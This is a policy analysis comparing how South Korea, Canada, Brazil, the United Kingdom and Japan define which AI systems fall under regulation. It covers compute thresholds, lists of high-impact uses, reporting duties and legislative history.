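Both problems can be partly fixed. Evaluators can calculate the score per character instead of per token, and with full access to a model they can look for artificially flattened probabilities. They would also need texts that no developer had used in training, since a model that has memorised a text predicts it very well. These texts would have to stay secret, so outsiders could know the limit but could not repeat the test.

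Abilities that the score does not reflect are harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict ordinary text, so it can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without lowering its perplexity. Letting a model reason longer before it answers has the same effect. A laboratory that reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put the rest of its computing power into reinforcement learning. A rule based on perplexity would need a second measure to prevent this.

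Average perplexity over general text can also hide the specific abilities that worry governments. Code with exploitable flaws makes up a tiny part of such text, so a model could become far better at finding those flaws while its perplexity barely changed. Officials could use perplexity to help choose which models to test for hacking, but they would still need to run the tests.

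## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a national AI law of the kind that the US Congress was still debating in late 2026. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the AI industry, for example with training data and help for start-ups, but Articles 31 to 36 impose duties on companies.

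Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, described South Korea as the first country with safety requirements for the most advanced AI systems. The claim holds for countries, but California's SB 53 had taken effect three weeks earlier.

### Three tracks

The Act's duties apply to developers, who make and provide AI, and to deployers, who build products or services on a developer's AI. People who only receive these products or services count as users and have no duties. The Act has three sets of duties, each of which applies under different conditions.

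| Track | What brings a system in | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (Article 32) | At least 10^26 training operations, and two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed field, with a significant effect on people | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records |
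| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative AI or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product relies on such AI, and label what generative AI produces |

A system can fall under more than one track. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a note from a Korean law firm, gives the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to screen loan applications. Suppose the model took 10^24 operations to train, and it recommends which loans to approve and writes the letters to applicants. The company has to meet the high-impact duties because credit screening is a listed use. It also has to tell applicants about the AI and label the letters. If the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the company might also have to meet the safety duties.

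The transparency duties do not apply when the use of AI is obvious or when a company uses it only internally. An ordinary generated picture can carry a watermark that only machines can read, but a deepfake needs a label that people will clearly notice.

### The test behind the number

Article 32 leaves its trigger to an enforcement decree. Under the final decree, as Shin & Kim and the software industry group BSA (2026) describe it, a system must meet three conditions:

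- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total
- it uses cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

This is a joint test, so compute alone is not enough. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) wrongly presents 10^26 operations as sufficient, and BSA uses the same shorthand later in its submission. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) reports that the ministry's draft safety notice of September 2025 already included all three conditions, so the extra ones were not a late concession to industry.

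The two further conditions can only exclude models, not bring more into scope. Korea has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate smaller models, so Article 32 cannot cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it is very good at cyberattacks. Few known models exceed 10^26 operations, and the safety track might apply to none of them if the ministry reads the other conditions strictly.

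One advantage of the condition about cutting-edge technology is that it adjusts as the field advances. By late 2026, for example, xAI could argue that Grok-3 was no longer cutting-edge, although its estimated training compute is well above 10^26. As more models pass the compute threshold, older ones could stop qualifying without anyone having to raise it.

Adding two conditions to the compute threshold makes it harder to predict whether Article 32 applies. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but the other two conditions, as the lawyers and BSA describe them, have no benchmark or score. Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry whether its AI is high-impact, but the Act appears to have no matching procedure for Article 32.

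Several accounts also mistakenly give the threshold as a speed rather than a total number of operations. An English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's own press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to operations "per second" in the main text but to a total in the attachment. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* repeats the mistake and adds a footnote defining FLOPs as a measure of speed. A speed of 10^26 operations per second would require about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips and is a million times the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

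### Why a decree, and why 10^26

The Act most likely leaves the number out because the government can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. It can also amend one quickly, as changes to the decree that the ministry proposed on 21 May 2026 were due to take effect on 21 July. Of the US laws and bills, SB 1047 and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act are the most similar, since each would have let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold.

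Delegation also gives the choice to a ministry that wants the industry to grow. The ministry wrote that it had put promotion ahead of regulation and kept the rules to the necessary minimum.

It justified the 10^26 threshold by citing regulatory trends abroad, with the US figure as its example, and advances in AI technology. An attachment cites both the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 but does not explain why Korea chose the higher figure. Advances in technology don't explain the choice either, since they can justify raising or lowering a threshold.

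The American precedent was also weaker than it seems. The ministry's drafts contained the 10^26 figure by 17 September 2025. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of that figure, eight months earlier, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. So no US statute in force contained the figure when Korea first proposed to follow the US standard. The reference to California was accurate by November, but it added no evidence that danger begins at 10^26.

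### Counting the operations

In 2026 the ministry drafted a new version of the notice on how companies are to carry out the safety duties. According to BSA, under the draft a developer must count all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but may leave out operations that did not materially improve the model's performance.

The exception could determine whether a model near the threshold is in scope. Suppose a developer used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, including 1.5 × 10^25 on training that it later abandoned. Excluding the abandoned training lowers the total to 9.5 × 10^25 and puts the model out of scope. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution, and developers would have a reason to interpret the term in their own favor.

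The draft would also impose all the duties of Article 32 on a company that brings someone else's model into scope through a "substantial change". If one company trains a model and an unrelated company trains it further, bringing the total past 10^26 operations, SB 53 probably covers neither. The Korean draft would make the second company responsible for the whole model, provided the other two conditions were met, and the first company would owe nothing.

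BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants a company that modifies another developer's model to be responsible only for the risks its changes create. It points out that a company fine-tuning a model usually cannot see the original training data or test results. This is a fair objection to the duty to assess risks from the development stage. But BSA also doesn't want the original developer to be automatically responsible for later changes, and its proposal would leave nobody with a duty to assess risks from the original training.

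An operator would have to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning about it, compared with the usual 15 days in California. After that report, it would have 7 days to describe its first response and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

BSA has a stronger argument against the definition of an accident, which covers any actual infringement of basic rights. Under the Korean constitution, these rights include privacy, expression, property and the choice of occupation, so a company might have to decide within a day whether a chatbot's false statement about somebody is an accident. BSA suggests limiting reports to cases of death, serious injury or major property damage.

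BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until a study group had finished. The ministry set up this group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations in March 2026 to look for improvements to the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether total training compute is still the right criterion. The notice was still a draft in August, seven months after the duty took effect, so companies had only the Act, the decree and non-binding guidelines to follow.

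### How a system becomes high-impact

The high-impact track does not use compute as a criterion. A company first checks whether its system is used in one of ten fields, which Bae, Kim & Lee list as energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, criminal investigation and arrest, decisions such as hiring and credit that materially affect people's rights, transport, public services, and the assessment of pupils. The Act also lets the government add fields by decree (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

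A system in a listed field qualifies only if it could also significantly affect someone's life, physical safety or basic rights, which the company has to judge. The decree's factors include how severe the harm would be, how often it might happen and what is particular to the field. A program that ranks job applicants would probably qualify. A program that finds free interview rooms is also used in hiring, but it is very unlikely to harm anyone.

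Under the ministry's draft guidelines, whether an AI system is high-impact also depends on how much risk it adds to what already exists. If a hospital already calculates doses with ordinary software, for example, the test is how much more danger an AI system would bring. Using AI in a risky activity therefore does not automatically make it high-impact. This is sensible for a tool that makes a dangerous job safer, but it gives companies room to dispute the classification, because someone has to estimate how often the old method went wrong.

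A company that is unsure can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30 days. The lender in the earlier example might therefore wait two months to launch its service.

Once a system qualifies, its operator must keep its safety documents for five years and publish the main points, leaving out trade secrets. Equivalent measures under another law count, so a maker of medical software need not do the same work twice. Operators need only make an effort to assess the system's effect on basic rights, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way.

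The Act sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $21,000 at 1,450 won to the dollar, for a company that fails to give users advance notice, appoint a required representative or obey a corrective order. The maximum under SB 53 is almost 50 times as high. For a large company, the corrective order itself and the publicity are greater risks than the fine.

### Revenue and users

Korea uses company size for a different purpose from the US states. Article 36 requires some foreign companies without an address or place of business in Korea to appoint a local representative, who helps them submit safety results and deal with the ministry. According to Shin & Kim, a company needs one if it meets any of these criteria:

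- revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $690 million) in the previous year
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.9 million) from AI services in the previous year
- more than one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying a corrective order

A company needs to meet only one of these criteria, and the revenue thresholds do not appear to be limited to sales in Korea. A foreign retailer with large sales at home could therefore need a representative for a small AI service with a few thousand Korean customers.

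The safety track has no revenue criterion. A laboratory without sales, which has only light duties under SB 53, would have to meet every obligation in Article 32 if it offered its model in Korea and met the other two conditions. But it might not need a representative in Korea, because it has no revenue and may have few Korean users. The ministry would then have to pursue a foreign company that has no representative in the country.

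### Objections and the grace period

The ministry published its first draft decree on 8 September 2025 and opened a formal comment period on 12 November. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called labelling and compute thresholds "blunt obligations" and wanted oversight based on how systems perform. The technology industry group CCIA (2025) raised concerns about transparency, impact assessments and the process for deciding what is high-impact.

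Civil society groups considered the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). One of their main complaints was that the safety duties applied to too few systems. This is true of Article 32, since few models exceed the 10^26 threshold. It is less true of the high-impact track, which can cover a small company's hiring software.

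The ministry made few changes in response to either side. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported on 24 December that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted and had rejected calls to suspend the duties. One change was to the criteria for needing a local representative. Under the November draft, a company could need one just because the ministry had asked it for data after an incident. The final decree instead refers to companies that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*.

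Industry benefited more from the grace period. The ministry promised not to impose fines until at least 22 January 2027. It also said it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The Act's duties, however, have applied since January 2026.

Companies can put questions to a government help desk, which had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). Almost any company with a chatbot has to think about labels, but few could ever train a model with 10^26 operations.

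### Amendments since January 2026

The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes among the changes. The parts that needed a new decree, on public purchasing and on groups with poor access to AI, took effect later, on 21 July. The amendments did not change the 10^26 threshold or the list of high-impact fields.

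Some later bills would change who the Act covers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Depending on its details, this could cover capable models below 10^26, which Article 32 does not. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work or manage staff, because the current list mentions hiring but not the treatment of employees afterwards. Both bills were still before the Assembly in early August.

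On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026). Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, are to get a separate law. Ten days later Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the Act for leaving it unclear which company owes which duty, according to 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). Kang added that the Act lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

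## Canada's AIDA and Brazil's AI bill

Canada and Brazil drafted laws that relied mainly on how AI is used and had no compute threshold, unlike South Korea's Act, which combines a compute threshold with a list of uses. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's passed the Senate in December 2024 but slowed in the Chamber of Deputies. The drafters in both countries later wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI.

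### The missing definition in AIDA

The Canadian government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact systems". Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows that the 2022 definition of these systems covered any system that met criteria set out in regulations. The government had not yet written those regulations.

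Officials presented the gap as a way to keep the law flexible. In their companion document, reproduced in AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, they called the framework a first step towards a new regulatory system. The industry department, ISED (2023), later added that countries had not yet agreed on key concepts when the government tabled the bill. The regulations, like Korea's decree, would have been easier to change than an Act.

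The regulations defining "high-impact" systems would have taken about two years to complete. Barry Sookman's *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023) gives the timetable: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three more months of consultation and three months to finish. AIDA could not have come into force before 2025. Until the regulations were written, neither companies nor the members of Parliament voting on the bill could tell from its text whether a program that ranks job applicants, for example, was high-impact.

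Elizabeth May of the Green Party told the House of Commons in March 2023 that the definition was a tautology (openparliament.ca). Businesses and digital rights advocates also found it too vague, according to *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* (Hemmadi, 2023). The law firm BLG (2023) noted that everyone responsible for an AI system would have to classify it under rules that did not exist.

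The companion document responded to this criticism by listing factors, such as evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights. But the list was not exhaustive, so companies still had no test they could apply.

### Seven classes of use

The bill went to the House industry committee in April 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023). On 28 November the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee amendments that put a definition in the Act itself. A system would be high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within these classes:

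- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide a service to a person, which type, at what cost and with what priority
- use of biometric information to identify people, except to confirm their identity with consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- moderation or ranking of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
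- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which other rules already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- help for police officers in their law enforcement work

Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm the system's intended and foreseeable uses could cause, reduce the risks, test whether its precautions worked and allow for human oversight. The operator would have had to publish a plain description of the system. If the system caused serious harm, the operator would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and stop the system until the problem was fixed.

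The amendments did not exempt small companies. A company's size affected only how elaborate its internal accountability rules had to be and how the Commissioner enforced the law.

Some classes of high-impact system were very broad. A gym that used AI to decide which members got a discount would have been covered, because the AI set the cost of a service to an individual. ISED replied that a low-risk use would need only minimal precautions, but the gym would still have had to work out what those were. Korea avoids such broad coverage by also requiring a significant effect on people.

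The cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation. It would have had to consider how severe the possible harm was, who might suffer it and whether another law already dealt with it. This kept most of the flexibility the government wanted and still gave companies a list to start from. The Commissioner could also have required a company to submit its classification of its system and, if the classification was wrong, told the company so and explained why.

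### Canada's rules for general-purpose systems

The same amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some its developers had not thought of. The definition set no minimum for size, number of users or capability.

Most duties resembled those for high-impact systems, with two additions. The provider of a system that generated text, images, audio or video had to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated. Before release, it also had to have a qualified third party assess its compliance with the rules. A start-up with a simple chatbot trained with 10^21 operations would therefore have needed an outside assessor, while the maker of a hiring program would not.

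The duties would have begun only when a company made its system available or used it in international or interprovincial trade. A laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and kept it for research would have had none of these duties, even if the model's weights were easy to steal. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer is covered when it starts training.

### After prorogation

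Bill C-27 lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to KYE Protocol's compliance checklist *AIDA*. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bills still before Parliament.

No AI statute immediately replaced AIDA. Privacy and human rights law still applied to many of the listed uses, but the government had proposed AIDA because it thought those laws left gaps. Companies could also follow the government's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, launched in September 2023. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said that June that he would put more weight on economic benefits and less on regulation.

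### Brazil's lists

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023. A commission of legal experts had drafted it on the principle that regulation should follow the risks of each context, according to the law firm BMA. The original text, translated in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), prohibited a few uses and listed 14 high-risk ones, including recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control.

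The Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rewrote the bill several times before the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. Four senators voted against it, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The approved text sorts uses by risk. Prohibited systems include weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes, according to Vilela in the newspaper BSB Capital. The text also bans systems that help people produce or spread child sexual abuse material.

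High-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements on transparency, safety and human oversight. One senator proposed deleting the entry on work from the high-risk list, and another wanted to exempt AI systems used in courts under human supervision. Gomes rejected both changes in *Complementação de Voto*. He argued that human supervision does not necessarily make an AI system less risky, because people may trust its results too readily. He narrowed the entry on education to systems that help decide which students to admit or that assess their progress.

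Regulators can add new high-risk uses. Gomes argued in the committee session of 5 December (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024) that a closed list would make the law static and unfairly benefit companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. To limit regulators' power to expand the list, he required them to give reasons for each addition.

He also removed large-scale deployment from the criteria for adding systems, arguing that most AI systems use large amounts of data. That is a poor reason, because the criterion in the 2023 text referred to the number of people affected, the area covered, and how long and how often the system operated, not the amount of data. Without it, regulators find it harder to justify adding a system on the ground that millions of people depend on it.

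### Systemic risk without a number

Gomes's report of November 2024 introduced "systemic risk" as a criterion for imposing extra duties on general-purpose AI. DataGuidance, a legal information service, translates the definition as potential adverse effects from general-purpose and generative systems "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". The definition contains no compute threshold, revenue test or benchmark score.

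Brazil's bill and the EU therefore use the term "systemic risk" for different tests. The EU presumes systemic risk from training compute. Under Brazil's bill, someone has to judge how a system could affect people's rights, so two models trained with the same compute can be classified differently. Suppose two companies each train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. One offers it to 30 million Brazilians, many of whom ask it about voting, benefits and medical care. The other sells it to 40 engineering firms for drafting manuals. The first model has a much stronger connection to fundamental rights, although neither would meet the EU's compute presumption.

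This test can cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, but a developer cannot calculate before training whether a model will meet it. The definition also sets no threshold for a "significant" impact. The test fits discrimination and threats to free expression better than theft of a model's weights, which may affect nobody's rights until someone misuses them.

A developer whose system has systemic risk must provide technical documentation and clear instructions to the companies that build on it, among other duties. Several senators wanted to limit the rules for general-purpose AI to systems already classed as high-risk. Gomes refused, saying that the rules were already limited to systems with systemic risk. The senators' version would have brought back the problem of listing uses, because the developer of a general-purpose model with no listed use would have had no duties.

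### The fight over recommendation systems

Technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) lobbied against the bill for months. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed them and right-wing resistance for the failure of an earlier attempt to hold a committee vote. Shortly before the December vote, the site named Google and Meta among the opponents.

Three senators proposed removing an entry that classed AI in "internet applications" as high-risk, which could have covered the systems that choose posts for social media users. Gomes agreed, calling the entry too generic and a possible threat to freedom of expression. He rejected a narrower proposal to list only the large-scale distribution and ranking of content on services that children use. That proposal largely answered his complaint about vagueness, but he thought the bill's ban on systems for child sexual abuse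 material already protected minors. The ban does not cover other harmful content that a feed might show children, such as hundreds of videos about extreme dieting.

Gomes made a second change even later, on 5 December. He removed a rule that let regulators treat a system as high-risk because of dangers to the integrity of information or to democracy, and accepted an amendment under which only a separate law could regulate AI that moderates or recommends content. Two days earlier he had defended the rule, citing support for the idea at the United Nations and the G20, and rejected the amendment.

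Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed the rule at the opposition's request, and quoted a critic who called the removal a concession to move the bill forward. Such a concession explains the quick reversal better than any new evidence does. The platforms benefited, but the reporting does not show that they asked for the change. By then CNI had come to back the bill, and Gomes thanked it and the banking federation Febraban for their support.

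Canada's drafters, by contrast, had listed content moderation and ranking among their seven classes. They argued that these systems influence what a whole society sees and can harm children through feedback loops. This difference shows a political weakness of lists, which is that each entry gives the industry it covers a reason to fight for its removal. A compute threshold does not single out social media companies in this way.

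### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Senate sent the AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The bill goes back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it.

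Later that month a Chamber committee approved a separate, narrower bill on consumers' rights, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and discrimination audits. On 25 August Ribeiro was still the main bill's rapporteur while campaigning in that year's elections, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

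### Two models under both texts

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells a program that ranks job applicants. Its model has 100 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 10^8 × (2 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^18 operations, about one 80-millionth of the US threshold of 10^26. A second company offers a general-purpose chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and states no intended use. The table compares both systems with two others.

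| System | AIDA, as amended in November 2023 | Brazil's Senate text | Threshold of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring program, 1.2 × 10^18 operations | High-impact | High-risk | Not covered |
| General-purpose chatbot, 3 × 10^26 operations | General-purpose duties | Extra duties if it has systemic risk | Covered |
| Social media ranking system, 10^22 operations | High-impact | Not on the high-risk list | Not covered |
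| Protein-design model for research, 2 × 10^23 operations | Probably not covered | Probably not high-risk unless regulators add it | Not covered |

Both bills cover the hiring program, which no compute threshold covers. Neither reliably covers the protein model, which is too specialised to count as general-purpose and has no obvious place on either bill's list. The 2023 US executive order set a lower compute threshold for such models.

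If an employer pastes 500 applications into the chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot does the same job as the hiring program. Under AIDA, its provider could have said that it never intended this use, so the hiring duties might have applied to nobody. ISED expected many providers to block high-impact uses, but the amendments did not expressly require them to. Brazil's text deals with this better. Gomes rejected proposals to keep a company's legal role the same when only the purpose changes, because a new purpose can raise the risk by itself. The employer might therefore take on further duties.

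AIDA had another gap if the second company published only its model's weights. The amendments distinguished a "machine learning model" from a complete AI system, and gave a model's developer duties only when it supplied the model for use in a high-impact system. A developer that specified no use could have argued that it had no duties. A start-up that built a hiring tool on those weights would then have had to ensure that someone had taken proper measures with the training data, which the start-up had probably never seen.

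### The case for regulating use

ISED argued that each class of use has different risks and needs different precautions. A police tool and a hospital tool can go wrong in different ways, even if they share a model. A system's use also indicates whom it may harm, which matters in a law meant to prevent discrimination. Gomes's November report described use and application as the bill's main object and exempted most testing and development before release to avoid holding back innovation. He also gave a large role to existing regulators, who already know their industries.

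These are good reasons in hiring, credit and policing, but much weaker ones for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. ISED accepted this when it wrote that providers encourage people to use such systems in "creative, unanticipated ways". Brazil's 2023 text had required the provider of a general-purpose system to state its intended purposes, but a provider could state only harmless purposes and its customers could still find others.

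Officials can add a use to a list when it appears, which works for a harm that builds up slowly, such as biased hiring, because regulators can study the first cases and protect later applicants. It works badly if the first case is a successful attack on a power grid. AIDA's amendments would have partly solved this problem by making providers assess every reasonably foreseeable use of a general-purpose system, including uses not on the list. This approach would have depended heavily on the outside assessor, because a provider that looked hard for dangerous uses would have had more risks to reduce than one that barely looked.

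## The United Kingdom and Japan

Canada and Brazil built their bills around the uses of AI. Officials in the United Kingdom and Japan came closer to a legal criterion aimed at the largest models, but neither country enacted one. Britain has no law on frontier models and relies on companies to volunteer them for testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI). Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 with no compute threshold or penalties.

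### A British test without a number

The Conservative government's March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. It gave them five principles to apply in their own fields, according to AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A medical regulator would apply the principles to diagnosis and a financial regulator to lending, so a system's use mattered more than its size.

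In February 2024 the science ministry, DSIT, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on these plans. By then the government saw a gap in regulation, because highly capable general-purpose systems have so many uses that no single regulator is clearly responsible for them, as Mayer Brown's *A principles-based approach* (2024) explains. Companies that use such a system may also be badly placed to understand or reduce its risks.

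The government's announcement, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop these systems. According to A&O Shearman's *What is in store for UK AI*, the government expected to identify these developers by compute and capability, and possible duties included obtaining permits or licences before release. The response set no threshold for either criterion. The government could have combined the two in a single test, or used compute to select which systems to test for capability, as Heim and Koessler recommended.

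UK ministers chose to wait because they thought that even narrowly targeted rules, if introduced too soon, could fail to address the risks, quickly become outdated and stifle innovation, Mayer Brown reports. Lawyers expected an update on the new duties by the end of 2024, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, but a general election came first.

### The postponed bill

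Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but did not name a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would follow in 2025 and make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding.

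In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. By June, the newspaper reported, Kyle was planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next parliamentary session. That session had begun by November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

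The government's statements about legislation that autumn were mixed. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

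On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

### A use-based trigger in the cyber bill

Seven weeks before Reynolds spoke, the government had proposed some power over AI developers in a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and health care. Smith (2026) opposes the clause in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused.

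As Smith describes the clause, a model's developer could come into scope as a critical supplier if an important customer, such as an energy company or a data centre, relies on the model. If an electricity network used a model trained with 10^24 operations to schedule repairs, the clause could cover the developer, even though the model is below every threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. The clause would probably not cover a laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and kept it in-house, because no essential service would depend on the model.

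Such a clause works well for the risk that a hospital's AI supplier fails or lets in an attacker. It does much less about the risk that a model helps someone attack a hospital that has never bought the model. The two positions are also hard to combine. Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it imposed a duty to test, but a power to demand tests from foreign suppliers carries some of the same risk.

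### Japan's move from designation to cooperation

In February 2024 a project team of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a law on responsible AI. Under this proposal, the government would have designated developers of foundation models above a certain scale and for certain purposes. The outline gave no figure for scale, so a developer could not have calculated whether it would be covered.

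The outline's list of duties resembled the voluntary commitments US companies made to the White House in 2023. The duties included testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and telling users when AI had generated content. Designated developers would have reported on their compliance, and the outline also proposed inspections and penalties.

The Japanese government then set up an expert panel under Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. In its interim report of February 2025, the panel advised ministers to rely on existing laws and guidelines, and to add legal restrictions only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to work. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Much of the act concerns research, computing facilities and training for workers.

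Article 7 requires companies that develop AI products or use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to collect information, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance or advice. The Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate, although privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply.

The duty to cooperate applies to a shop with a chatbot as well as to a laboratory that trains a model with 10^26 operations. Parliament could leave out a size test because the duty costs a small company almost nothing. The scope would have mattered far more under the 2024 outline, which included inspections and penalties.

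In December 2025, the government adopted guidelines and a basic plan under the Act. Through the guidelines, which are voluntary, it asks companies to match their precautions to the risk. In the plan, it aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and to strengthen the Japanese AI Safety Institute, which it created in 2024.

In an early case, Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government was looking into xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualised images and had asked Elon Musk's company X for improvements. Officials could act at once without calculating Grok's training compute, but they were responding to harm that had already happened.

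### Stated and inferred reasons

British ministers have publicly given two main reasons for having no frontier law. The first, from 2024, was that early rules would become outdated and hold back innovation. This is a good argument against fixing a number in a statute that only Parliament can amend, but a weaker one against any threshold, because Parliament could let ministers change the figure, as South Korea does by decree. The government had also proposed to combine compute with capability, which would have reduced its dependence on either. DeepSeek-V3 later strengthened the case against fixed thresholds, but it appeared ten months after ministers decided to wait.

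The second reason, and the main one by 2026, is access to foreign models. Reynolds asked what would happen if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. The leading developers are mostly American or Chinese, and a company unwilling to comply could leave Britain out of a release.

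How likely that is depends on the duty. A licence requirement could delay a release for months, while a duty to publish a safety framework, like California's, adds little work for a developer that already publishes one. South Korea, whose economy is smaller than Britain's, has had a threshold of 10^26 operations since January 2026, so one country can pass such a law. This does not prove that a country can impose strict rules without losing access to models, because few models meet the Korean test and the government has suspended fines. But it suggests that Reynolds objects more to compulsory testing than to a threshold.

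Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, to show that regulation already delays models. Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or the companies' own plans must explain its figure. The EU has a compute threshold and much other digital regulation, yet its figure was only four percentage points higher. However, the UK is a smaller market, so a developer could more easily skip it.

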